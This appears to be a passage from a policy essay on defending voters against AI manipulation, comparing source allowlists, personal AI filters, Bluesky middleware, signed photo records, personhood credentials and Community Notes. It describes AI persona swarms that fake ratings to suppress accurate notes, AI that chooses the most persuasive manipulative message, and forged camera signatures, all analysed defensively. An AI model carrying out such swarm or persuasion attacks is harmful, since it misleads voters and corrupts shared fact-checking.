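### What separates a contestable list from a coercive one

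These systems differ most importantly in how they treat a source that nobody has assessed. People could still read the retired economist's new website about fishing quotas under Wikipedia's ratings, NewsGuard's or Article 18, but it wouldn't load on a restricted Russian phone. Publishing good criteria can't make up for this, because even a fair list-keeper needs time to assess the site, and the referendum may be over by then.

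This also affects whether anyone can find the list-keeper's mistakes. A critic of NewsGuard can read a low-rated site and decide whether it deserved the score. Kashmiris couldn't do this with the pages their government had blocked, since they could see at most a few lines in a search result. Outsiders can study such a list, as Lakshané and Waghre did, but the people restricted to it must largely trust its judgments.

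An appeal needs a decision-maker who doesn't depend on the list-keeper. By that test, the democratic lists are weaker than they look, since NewsGuard judges complaints about itself and Wikipedia's editors hear appeals against other editors. Article 18 does better, at least as written. An internal appeal is tolerable if a source keeps its readers during the dispute, but it would be far too weak for a list that could shut a newspaper down. That kind of list would need appeals to a court, published reasons, and a deadline short enough for the newspaper to survive the wait.

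Lists that a government adopts in an emergency need an expiry date as well, and someone other than the list-keeper should decide whether to renew them. Comparing each entry with the list's stated purpose also helps. Banks and taxi apps belong on a list of services that people need during a drone attack, but Solovyov Live doesn't, so its addition in April 2026 was a sign that the purpose had changed.

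A contestable list can become coercive when it is put to a new use, even if its contents stay the same. Suppose a popular AI assistant fetched only pages from sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable". It would never show its users sources the editors had not discussed, even though the editors meant nothing by leaving them out. Lobbyists would have much more reason to join the noticeboard discussions, and an excluded newspaper might have to persuade volunteers who had never agreed to decide what the assistant could read. A law that required such a list would extend these effects to every assistant. Anyone who adopts someone else's ratings therefore has to decide separately how to treat unrated sources, and provide an appeals process for the new use.

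## Filters that users choose for themselves

The fifth premise is that no defence that concentrates power less would protect people well enough. One possible exception is the personal filter, software that screens what reaches a user according to that user's own choices. It can work from a list, but an AI filter can also read each message and judge its contents. The retired economist's new page on fishing quotas could then reach a voter in its first week, without waiting for a list-keeper to assess it. Anyone who took control of the filter would gain power only over the people who used it.

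### Could a filter recognise manipulation?

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this online. Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had written a story about a future in which most people never come across manipulative messages. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, asked how people would avoid such messages except by blocking everyone outside a bubble of trusted AIs and people.

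In Christiano's answer, people would ignore most messages from strangers. Automated systems would read nearly everything else first and tell the recipient what effect the sender wanted. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that an attack would cost them something even if the filter caught it late or only occasionally.

Suppose the operator of a swarm sends a million messages with a $1 deposit on each, and filters catch 5% of them. The operator forfeits $50,000, although 95% of the messages got through. An honest sender gets the money back, but a campaigner who wanted to write to 10,000 voters would first need $10,000. Somebody would also have to rule on disputed deposits, and would gain some of the power that a list-keeper has.

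Christiano's most important claim was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker's AI might draft many messages, predict how the recipient would react to each, and send the one it expects to work best. If it can predict that a message will change someone's mind for a reason that person wouldn't endorse, an equally good AI working for the recipient can predict this too and warn them. One of the persuasion experiments similarly used a model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen drafts. A defender with a copy of that model could use it to score incoming messages.

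The claim depends on both sides having equally good AI. A government can spend far more on one campaign than a voter can on a filter, but a company that sells filters can spread its costs over millions of customers. A high persuasiveness score also doesn't prove manipulation, because good arguments are persuasive too.

Dai's reply addressed this second difficulty. Suppose someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for as long as it takes, until Christiano adopts some ideology and starts to spread it. Every message might look like ordinary conversation about ethics. Dai guessed that a filter could learn what the real Dai would be likely to say and flag anything unusual. But if Dai then had an honest change of mind, Dai's own AI would warn that mentioning it could get Dai blocked. Moral progress would come to depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought.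 For example, a filter trained on the usual opinions of slave owners would have flagged one who began to argue for abolition. The mistake would also be hard to correct, since anyone who proposed a better filter might look like an attacker.

Christiano had in mind a filter that would judge a message by what it does, not by whether the sender sounds normal. It would explain the error in a false claim and help the user respond to a threat in the way the user thought best. Dai answered that an attack could rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the user nor the AI could detect, because nobody has a reliable way to tell a correct philosophical argument from a convincing but incorrect one.

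Christiano then realised that he and Dai had been discussing different situations. He had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, while Dai had been thinking of people trying to work out together what is right. Christiano suggested putting off discussions of what is right until the dangerous period was over, but worried that people would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them.

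Christiano also accepted that a filter might detect which way a message pushed but not whether it was just a good argument, because the filter had no access to the drafts the attacker had thrown away. Repetition might reveal an attacker. If honest remarks push each way equally often, ten in a row would push in one chosen direction by chance about once in 1,000 times. But a sincere believer also argues in one direction. The exchange ends without settling how a filter could protect an open discussion of values.

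Christiano is more convincing about facts, such as who would control Iceland's fishing quotas, because a filter can look for evidence and explain what is wrong with a claim, but Dai is more convincing about values, where a filter that blocks unfamiliar opinions may do more harm than the manipulator. Even Christiano, who compared the whole problem to computer security, thought it might be "too hard for civilization to cope with", although not especially hard in principle. People often fail to install protection that already exists, so it matters whether they would choose a filter at all.

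### Middleware, and how Bluesky tried it

For years, scholars have proposed letting users choose who filters their social media. Under this proposal, known as middleware, each user would choose independent firms or groups to select, rank or moderate a platform's posts. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, give examples from earlier work, including a fact-checking service from a trusted news source and a family-friendly version of a feed. Before Iceland's referendum, a university could have offered one filter and a fishing union another for the same posts.

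Supporters expect middleware to make political pressure harder to apply, because a government can influence a handful of platforms much more easily than hundreds of filter-makers. Tech Policy Press' *Composable Moderation May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure* similarly argues that a network whose moderation rules all come from one company gives governments and powerful users a single target. Critics reply that middleware would share people's data with many more firms, that nobody has explained who would pay for it, and that users might find the choices confusing or tiring.

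Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, has implemented a version of middleware in two ways. First, since 2023 its users have been able to choose feeds that other people create. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no limits on what the list contains, according to *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg's (2026) account of a feed they run.

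The other part is labelling services, which read the public stream of posts and attach marks such as "spam" or "intolerant". Each service suggests whether the app should hide a marked post, show a warning or do nothing, and users can generally change that setting. Anyone can run one. For instance, a university laboratory could mark posts that seemed to come from a swarm, and only its subscribers would see the marks.

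These services differ in how they treat an unknown source. A labelling service that hides posts works like a blocklist, because posts with no label get through. A feed that draws only on named accounts works like an allowlist, but the user can switch to another feed with a swipe, and the excluded posts remain available.

### What people do with the choice

Bluesky had 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, according to Bluesky (2026). Zhou and colleagues report that by September 2026 it had over 45 million, who could choose from more than 100,000 custom feeds. Many of these feeds each have tens of thousands of users, a small fraction of the network.

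Greenwood and Garg's feed, Paper Skygest, shows each user posts about academic papers from the accounts that user follows. In its first six months it averaged 1,029 users a day, about one in 1,000 of Bluesky's more than one million daily users. Of the people who got past its introductory notices, about half had largely stopped using it after the first week. The rest were using it almost as much 16 weeks later as in their second week. A feed for academics has a limited audience, so these figures don't measure the demand for filters in general. But they fit the experiment with search engines, in which many people kept an alternative once they had tried it.

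Most people start with Bluesky's defaults. Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) explains that new users get a few default feeds, which they can swap for others. The developer Suder (2025) says the first one they see is an official feed with special features in the app that independent feeds couldn't use. Bluesky's own labelling service is also on by default for everyone, while users have to find and subscribe to independent ones.

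For most users, then, the default labelling service is the filter that matters most. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which means it missed nearly four out of five. These were the researchers' own judgments, and other people might judge differently. The service does little about political manipulation. Almost 90% of the labels the researchers collected for 2025 were for pornographic or other sexual posts.

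Bluesky's users do more filtering with blocklists. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) studies how they block accounts, including through lists they share. Queen Mary University of London, where some of the team work, reports that this blocking goes far beyond official moderation and affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content. A block may hide a post from only a few people, so the figure doesn't mean that most posts are hard to find. It does suggest that many people will use a filter if someone else has made it and they can adopt it with one click.

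There is little evidence that filters users choose for themselves stop manipulation. Most custom feeds select posts by keyword, so a swarm of accounts could get into a feed about fishing quotas just by mentioning fishing quotas. In 2025 Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts that it linked to suspected influence operations, most of them probably Russian or otherwise aligned with foreign states. The company relied mainly on signs that accounts were working together, which a filter that reads only one person's messages would miss. An independent labelling service could look for some of the same signs in Bluesky's public data.

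Bluesky therefore shows that independent filters can exist on a large network, but it doesn't yet disprove the fifth premise, because a defence against AI manipulation has to protect people who never open the settings.

### Would everyone end up in a separate world?

If personal filters did become popular, they might divide people. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, described an extreme version in 2021. Ideologies whose followers work hard to keep and recruit members tend to grow, but at present their beliefs are passed on very imperfectly, as when children drift away from what their parents believe. AI tutors and companions could pass beliefs on much more faithfully. Parents who feared that a rival group's AI would manipulate their children would then have a reason to restrict the children to their own group's AI. Groups could become so isolated that they can no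 longer cooperate or learn from each other.

Barnes saw that this could also happen without anyone planning it, because an assistant that learns from users' approval will tend to give them good arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of the other side's. A personal filter trained the same way could make its user more one-sided while seeming more and more helpful.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a related argument in 2020. He expected ideological groups to use AI persuasion tools on their own members, to strengthen their loyalty, as well as on outsiders. Larger groups would have more money and data to build better tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. When a reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, Kokotajlo agreed that this might have been the better point to emphasise. Selective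 reporting seemed to him a bigger problem than fake news, and his examples of persuasion tools included the recommendation systems that choose people's news. By that standard, a personal filter is also a persuasion tool, and it matters who adjusts it.

Both were speculating, and neither thought the worst outcome likely. Kokotajlo expected a gradual decline in how well societies reason, not a collapse. Barnes noted that past predictions of such a decline had often been wrong, and guessed that AI persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as alignment failures.

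Bluesky's feeds also seem unlikely to isolate their users. The creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed run feeds on subjects such as board games, nature and science, and users keep several feeds side by side. Someone could use ten of them and still meet people who disagree about the EU. To isolate a person, one filter would have to cover nearly everything they read, which an AI assistant could do much more easily than a feed. Children are most at risk because somebody else chooses their filter.

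Fragmentation also has to be weighed against the danger of everyone using the same list. Suppose that any list or filter has a 5% chance of being controlled by a manipulator, and that 100 filters would each have the same number of users.

| Arrangement | Chance that some people are misled | Chance that most people are misled |
|---|---:|---:|
| One list for everybody | 5% | 5% |
| 100 independent filters | 99.4% | Almost zero |
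| 100 filters, 80 of them on one AI model | 66% | 5% |

In the last row, the risk for the 80 filters comes from the model they share, and the other 20 are independent. In each of the three cases, 5% of people are misled on average. With one list, either everybody is misled or, more likely, nobody is. With 100 independent filters, a few groups are almost certain to be misled, but outsiders can notice and tell them, and different manipulators may push in different directions.

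Before a referendum, many separate filters are much safer than one that most people share, because a few misled groups are less likely to change the result than a misled majority. The advantage is smaller when success depends on nearly everyone cooperating, as in an epidemic, since a group that rejects all outside advice can put others at risk. It also shrinks if the filters block warnings from outsiders, because small groups could then reason well among themselves but not share what they learned. The safety of having many filters therefore depends on whether people can hear from users of other filters, as well as on the number of filters.

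### How control gathers again

Having 100 brands of filter could still leave most of the danger of a single list, as the last row of the table shows. Few companies have the skills and money to build a leading AI model, so most filter-makers will probably rent one from those companies. The owner of a popular model, or a government that put pressure on the owner, could then change how dozens of filters judged a news source without telling the filter-makers.

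Bluesky already depends in a similar way on an outside company, Hive. It sends Hive every image and video that users upload, then converts Hive's verdicts into labels. Automated systems applied 95% of Bluesky's 16.5 million labels in 2025, mostly to adult content. Automated labelling is a sensible way to check half a million images and videos a day, and an error about nudity does little political harm. If a network relied on one firm in the same way to detect political manipulation, that firm would have a good deal of power over belief, although few users would have heard of it.

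Control over the tools for making filters can also become concentrated. A single independent service, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024. Anyone who broke into it could have interfered with thousands of feeds made by unrelated creators. Zhou and colleagues also found that Bluesky has better data than feed creators on how people respond to posts, and that only a handful of creators have the skill to build advanced feeds without ready-made tools. Both help Bluesky's default feed stay ahead of its competitors.

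Governments can also impose filters through the platform. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national rules. These services apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the settings. Singh and colleagues found only 68 labels from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one and none from the other two. Nearly all of these labels hid a post or an account. Although the numbers are tiny, the services show that the platform can add a compulsory filter to the ones a user has chosen.

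Filters that run on rival models may make the same mistakes, because AI companies train on much of the same public text. A false claim planted in that text could get past several filters. Different AI systems tend to cite the same outlets, but this is only indirect evidence about filters, since a model can cite the usual newspapers and still be good at detecting false claims. A user who gets the same verdict from two filters still shouldn't assume that it is twice as reliable.

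### Keeping filters independent

Outsiders could test how much protection a second filter adds by sending the same 100 manipulative messages to both filters. If each misses ten and their errors are unrelated, only about one message will get past both. If eight of the ten are the same, the second filter catches only two that the first missed. Publishing these overlaps would be more useful than counting the brands of filter available. Researchers could audit Bluesky's default service because its labels are public. Other platforms and AI companies could publish similar records without revealing what any one user reads.

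Filter-makers should say which model they use and be able to replace it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this easier because the developer can't secretly change a copy on someone else's computer. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tests such models as moderators, using posts and official labels from Bluesky. Open-weight models don't solve the problem of shared training data, so a filter on a sensitive subject would benefit from material its makers had gathered and checked themselves.

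Running an independent filter costs money. The feed creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed are unpaid hobbyists who pay for their own servers, and they disagree about whether to earn anything beyond those costs. People in that position may give up, or accept help from somebody who wants influence. As with rival lists, several filters need enough income to refuse such help. Subscriptions or fixed-term public grants could provide it.

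Platforms would have to give independent filters the same data and app features that their own filters get, with limits to protect users' privacy. Users would need to be able to keep their settings when they switch filters. A free trial of another filter would probably lead more users to switch than a menu of options would, as it did with search engines.

A filter could also show its user a small random sample of what it had blocked, with a warning on each item. The user might then notice that the filter was blocking honest people who had changed their minds, which was Dai's concern, or everyone who disagreed with the user's own group, which was Barnes's. A sample of ordinary posts would carry little risk, because most people need more than one passing message to be persuaded of anything. Including threats or fraud in the sample would be a bad idea, and a small child's parent would have to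 look at the sample instead of the child.

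## Proof of origin, proof of personhood and crowd-written notes

A personal filter protects only the people who use it, but platforms could apply three other defences for everybody. Content Credentials record where an image came from, personhood credentials limit how many accounts one person can run, and crowd-written notes add corrections to misleading posts. None of these depends on anyone approving news sources, so they test the fifth premise, that no defence that is less concentrated is adequate.

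### How a photograph carries a signed record

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A reporter who photographs a minister signing a fishing agreement, for example, could attach Content Credentials to the photo.

1. The camera writes a record of when and how it took the picture, and calculates a code from the image that would change if anyone altered it.
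2. The camera signs the record and the code with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that links the key to the camera.
3. If the newspaper crops the photo, its editing software adds another signed record that describes the change.
4. A reader's browser or a checking website recalculates the code, tests the signatures and looks up whether a recognised authority issued the certificates.

This exposes a forger who alters the photo and passes it off as the newspaper's original, but not a staged scene or a false caption. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns that a valid record doesn't prove the content is true, and that viewers must still decide whether to trust the signer. The standard also covers text only when it is in formats such as PDFs and Office documents, so an ordinary web article has no signed record. That is a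 large gap, since the chatbots in the persuasion experiments changed people's minds with text.

The record is also easy to lose. Screenshots, conversion to another format and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Genuine photographs lose their records too, so a missing record leaves an image's origin unresolved, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). One remedy is an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the image, which can survive an upload and help a checker find a stored copy of the record.

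Platforms have been slow to use any of this. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight of them, and all eight removed the marker that identified it as synthetic, according to the AI Incident Database. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test with more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The results depended heavily on which company's tool had made the image. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Labelling can work when the AI company and the platform both cooperate, but a manipulator can pick a tool that adds no marker.

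Security researchers have also found problems with the signatures. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The team also changed the location stored in a photo from a Google phone without breaking its signature. A signed image from Arizona's election office passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none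 of their concerns.

### Who decides whose signature counts

Anyone can create a key and sign a fake with it, so checkers need to know which certificates to trust. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts, and approved checking tools must consult it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. This is an allowlist of certificate issuers rather than news sources.

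To get a certificate from one of these authorities, the maker of a camera or an editing program must join C2PA's conformance programme. C2PA says the programme vets products against strict requirements. But it initially asked applicants to declare their own compliance, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), and Golaszewski and colleagues found that it still relied largely on what companies reported about themselves. The list is therefore more likely to let in careless companies than to shut out honest ones.

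For now, the power to remove a company from this list gives little control over belief. A government that wanted to silence a newspaper would gain almost nothing by getting Nikon removed, because the paper could use another camera or publish unsigned photos. But if platforms began to hide unsigned images, a newspaper would need approved equipment to reach its readers with photos on those platforms, and C2PA would control which equipment was approved.

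A certificate can also name a publisher, which makes the system more like an allowlist of sources. IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* includes the news agency AFP and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, so that viewers can tell their videos from imitations. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced in October 2026 that the British government is trying out credentials on its own material for much the same reason. These uses protect known names without excluding anyone else. But if an AI assistant accepted pictures only from publishers on IPTC's list, IPTC would control which publishers' pictures the assistant could use.

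Signed records can also endanger anonymous sources. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker gives her name and email address when she installs editing software that adds a signed record to her videos. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the record might identify her. She could remove the record, but fewer viewers would believe her video if they had learned to distrust unsigned ones.

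### Proving that you are one person without saying which

*Personhood credentials* (2024) defines its subject as a digital certificate that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one. A typical system would work like this:

1. A voter visits an issuer, which might be a government office or a company that scans irises. The issuer checks that the voter is a real person and has not enrolled before.
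2. The voter's phone stores the credential.
3. When the voter opens an account on a social network, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the voter holds a valid credential, and it reveals nothing else about the voter.
4. The phone also calculates a code from the credential and the network's name. The voter always gets the same code on that network, which can therefore refuse a second account. Other networks receive different codes, so they can't match the voter's accounts.

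Sock puppets would become much more expensive. Someone who wanted 5,000 personas would need 5,000 real people to enrol and hand over their credentials. If each person charged $20, the operator would pay $100,000, and any of them could tell a journalist. The $20 is hypothetical, but even a low price would matter to the operator of a swarm, who can now add personas at almost no cost.

The credential proves that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show whether a person is writing. People could rent theirs to an AI system, or let an AI write everything on their one account. If a network accepted credentials from three issuers, one person might also get three accounts. People can also publish a false story on a website without a social network account.

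The issuer is the obvious chokepoint, because a government could refuse or cancel a dissident's credential and shut that person out of every service that required one. That would be worse than losing a place on an allowlist of news sources, because the dissident might also lose the means to complain. People without identity documents could lose access without anyone intending it. Governments could also issue credentials to citizens who don't exist. If a network accepted credentials from every state, the states that run swarms could certify their own personas. A network that accepted only trustworthy issuers would need an allowlist of issuers.

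The privacy of an online ID depends heavily on who issues it. Since July 2025, China has offered a voluntary internet ID that lets people prove their identity to a platform without giving it their name. But the police ministry runs the system and knows who holds each ID. A personhood credential is supposed to hide the holder's activity from the issuer as well, but users would need independent experts to confirm that it did.

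There is much less evidence about these credentials than about signed images or crowd-written notes. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a separate study of their design, describes systems that use iris patterns to check that each applicant is unique. The best-known iris project is World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data. Nobody has yet shown how well such a system would keep swarms off a large network.

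A network could limit the damage from a bad issuer by letting anyone post and asking for a credential only when it counts accounts, for example to decide which posts are trending. A dissident without a credential could still post. So could a swarm, but the swarm couldn't make its posts look popular as easily.

### How a bridging algorithm picks a note

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X, in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm then determines whether everyone will see the note under the post. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

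If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could approve whatever it liked. A bridging algorithm favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that X's algorithm uses to explain each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

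The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It estimates the raters' leanings from how they rated other notes, so nobody has to state their politics. As a basic rule, it shows a note if the note's helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about Iceland's fishing quotas. Eighty oppose EU membership and have a leaning of +1, and twenty support it and have a leaning of −1. The general average is 0.2, and no rater is unusually generous. With these numbers, a note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.2.

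| | Opponents who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | Share of all raters | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | Yes |

Note A gets more votes, but the algorithm attributes them to the raters' politics. Note B succeeds because 70% of each camp finds it helpful. The real calculation is more complicated and lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

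In the same example, the operator of a swarm could keep Note B hidden by adding fake supporters of membership who rate it as unhelpful. Eight would be enough, because only 14 of 28 supporters would then rate the note as helpful, and its helpfulness would fall to exactly 0.4. The same attack through the larger camp would take 32 fake opponents. The fake accounts would first have to build up a rating history that put them in the right camp, but AI personas could easily do that over time.

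Truong and colleagues tested this kind of attack with simulated raters and X's published code. X's algorithm tries to remove raters who consistently disagree with the rest. This worked while bad raters were rare, but once about 12% of raters always marked down helpful notes, no helpful notes appeared. The simulation may exaggerate the danger on X, since real attackers make mistakes and the company can look for other signs of fake accounts. The result is still a good reason to ask raters, at least, to prove that they are separate people.

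### What notes achieve, and how many never appear

Notes can slow the spread of a false post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on X in 2023. They compared posts that received a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it would have without one, but only 13.5% fewer views.

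Much of the sharing had already happened by then, so over a post's whole life the note reduced reposts by only 11.6%. Speed made a large difference:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in the post's total reposts |
|---|---:|
| 1 to 12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 0.1% |

Other research is less consistent. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one team estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but found no effect on engagement in a later analysis. The notes seem accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X's parent company, report that a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% entirely accurate.

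The bigger weakness is that most notes never appear. Truong and colleagues report that X showed only 8.3% of the notes people proposed up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, and that Meta showed about 6%. Decisions may have become faster since then. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports a median time of about six hours for notes that got a verdict. That median isn't directly comparable with the 26-hour average, which a few very slow notes could have raised.

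Some notes fail because they are bad, but most never get enough ratings for a decision. Others have plenty of support, but only from one camp. This drawback of bridging is greatest in politics, where X showed only 5.7% of the notes written by people. If one camp refuses to accept an accurate correction shortly before an election, the algorithm will probably keep it hidden.

### AI now writes half of the visible notes

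X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. At first, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that by May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing just over half of them. In June, a single system run by X's parent company wrote 52%.

This system, called the Community Writer, starts with posts users have questioned. Versions of the company's Grok model search the web and draft a note, and other models reject drafts that volunteers would probably dislike. Volunteers then rate the remaining notes alongside those from other writers, and the system deletes its own note if the early ratings are poor. Only people rate notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers helped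 raise the number of notes shown each day by 86% in about a year.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human-written notes on the same posts. Volunteer raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average. However, X showed the AI's notes less often than the human ones, probably because the AI usually submitted them later and they collected fewer ratings.

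A shortage of volunteers now limits crowd-written notes. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and people improve through suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made these notes more helpful, but that X showed them less often than other notes, largely because too few people took part.

Human raters can only approve or reject notes that have already been written. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a visible note had notes only from AI. If the company made its AI writer ignore false posts that favoured one party, raters would see nothing wrong with the notes they were shown. The platform could also change the algorithm or restrict who may rate. X publishes its code and data, so outsiders could do most of this research and might notice such changes. Meta and TikTok gave researchers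 no such access when Truong and colleagues wrote in 2025, so similar changes there would be much harder to detect.

Notes also depend on established news outlets. R Street found that AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and professional fact-checkers. A false story about a small harbour may get no note because none of these sources has looked into it.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

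Another approach is to judge each claim by the evidence for it, regardless of who publishes it. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argues that most of the work of finding out what is true is checking where a claim came from, what it depends on and what the best arguments against it are. People rarely have time for this, but AI could make the clerical part much faster.

Suppose five websites report that a harbour will lose 40% of its quota. An AI tool follows their links and finds that four of them copied the fifth, which cites a table in a government report. The table gives 40% as the worst of three scenarios, so it doesn't support the claim as written. The reader also now knows that the five websites amount to one source. In the earlier example of five agreeing sources, learning this alone would reduce the evidence from a factor of 243 to a factor of three.

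A claim-tracer could also help an unknown source. The retired economist with a new website could publish the data behind the estimate of fishing quotas, and a reader's assistant could check the calculation without knowing anything about the economist.

Tracing can't remove the need to trust sources. If a chain of evidence ends in an anonymous leak, an interview or a photograph, someone still has to decide whether that is genuine. The tool may also be unable to follow a link behind a paywall, or may misread what it finds, as AI search summaries sometimes do now. A popular tracer would become a chokepoint if people read only its verdict. It would be much safer if it showed each step, so that critics could identify any mistaken one. The method is promising but largely untested, and the Forethought commenter thinks getting people to want accurate answers may be the harder problem.

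### A fake local newspaper four days before a vote

Suppose a website called the Westfjords Courier appears four days before Iceland's referendum. It has a plausible design, invented reporters and a month of backdated stories about football and roadworks. Its main story says the government has secretly agreed to close three harbours if talks with the EU resume. The evidence is an AI-made photograph of a letter, and 500 AI personas share the story on social networks.

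| Defence | What it does to the attack | What it misses | What happens to an honest paper that opened last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist in AI assistants | Keeps the site out of answers from the start | Social networks, and any approved outlet that repeats the story | Assistants exclude it too |
| Content Credentials | Help a real newspaper or ministry show which images are its own | The article, and any unsigned photograph | Nothing, unless platforms hide unsigned images |
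| Personhood credentials | Reduce 500 personas to the number of people the operator can recruit | The website, and real people who believe the story | Nothing, if its staff can get credentials |
| Crowd-written notes | Put a correction under posts that link to the story | Everything people share before the note appears | Nothing, unless raters approve an unfair note |

The allowlist is the fastest of the four, but it works only inside assistants, and most voters who encountered the story would see it on social networks or hear it from a friend.

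Content Credentials would help the least here. The Courier doesn't claim to be an existing newspaper, and the missing signature on its photograph proves nothing. The operator might even photograph the forged letter with a camera that signs its pictures, and the photograph would then carry a genuine credential.

Personhood credentials would make the story look less popular, which matters if people are influenced by their neighbours. They would work best if the network had introduced them long before the campaign, because it couldn't enrol a whole electorate in four days.

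A note could do more, if it appeared. If an AI writer proposes one within an hour, and it has an 18% chance of being shown, the average for AI notes in R Street's data, the expected reduction in total reposts is about 4.5%, because a note in the first 12 hours reduces them by about a quarter. The real figure might be higher, because a widely shared post attracts more notes and more raters. X also copies notes to other posts that contain the same link or image, so the 500 personas' posts wouldn't each need a separate note. But supporters and opponents of membership would both have to accept the correction, and the writer would need something to cite. A prompt, detailed denial from the fisheries ministry would help, although some voters would expect the ministry to deny the claim whether or not it was true.

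Combining the defences would work better than any of them alone. Personhood checks would protect the people who rate notes from the swarm, and a claim-tracer could quickly give them evidence. It might show that someone registered the Courier's web address nine days ago, that its older stories are backdated, and that nobody else has seen the letter. The honest new newspaper would also have a recent address, but its readers could vouch for its local stories. The combination could still fail over four days, especially if the ministry responded slowly. In that case an assistant might reasonably refuse to repeat the harbour story from unknown sites until after the vote, but still allow those sites in its answers on other subjects.
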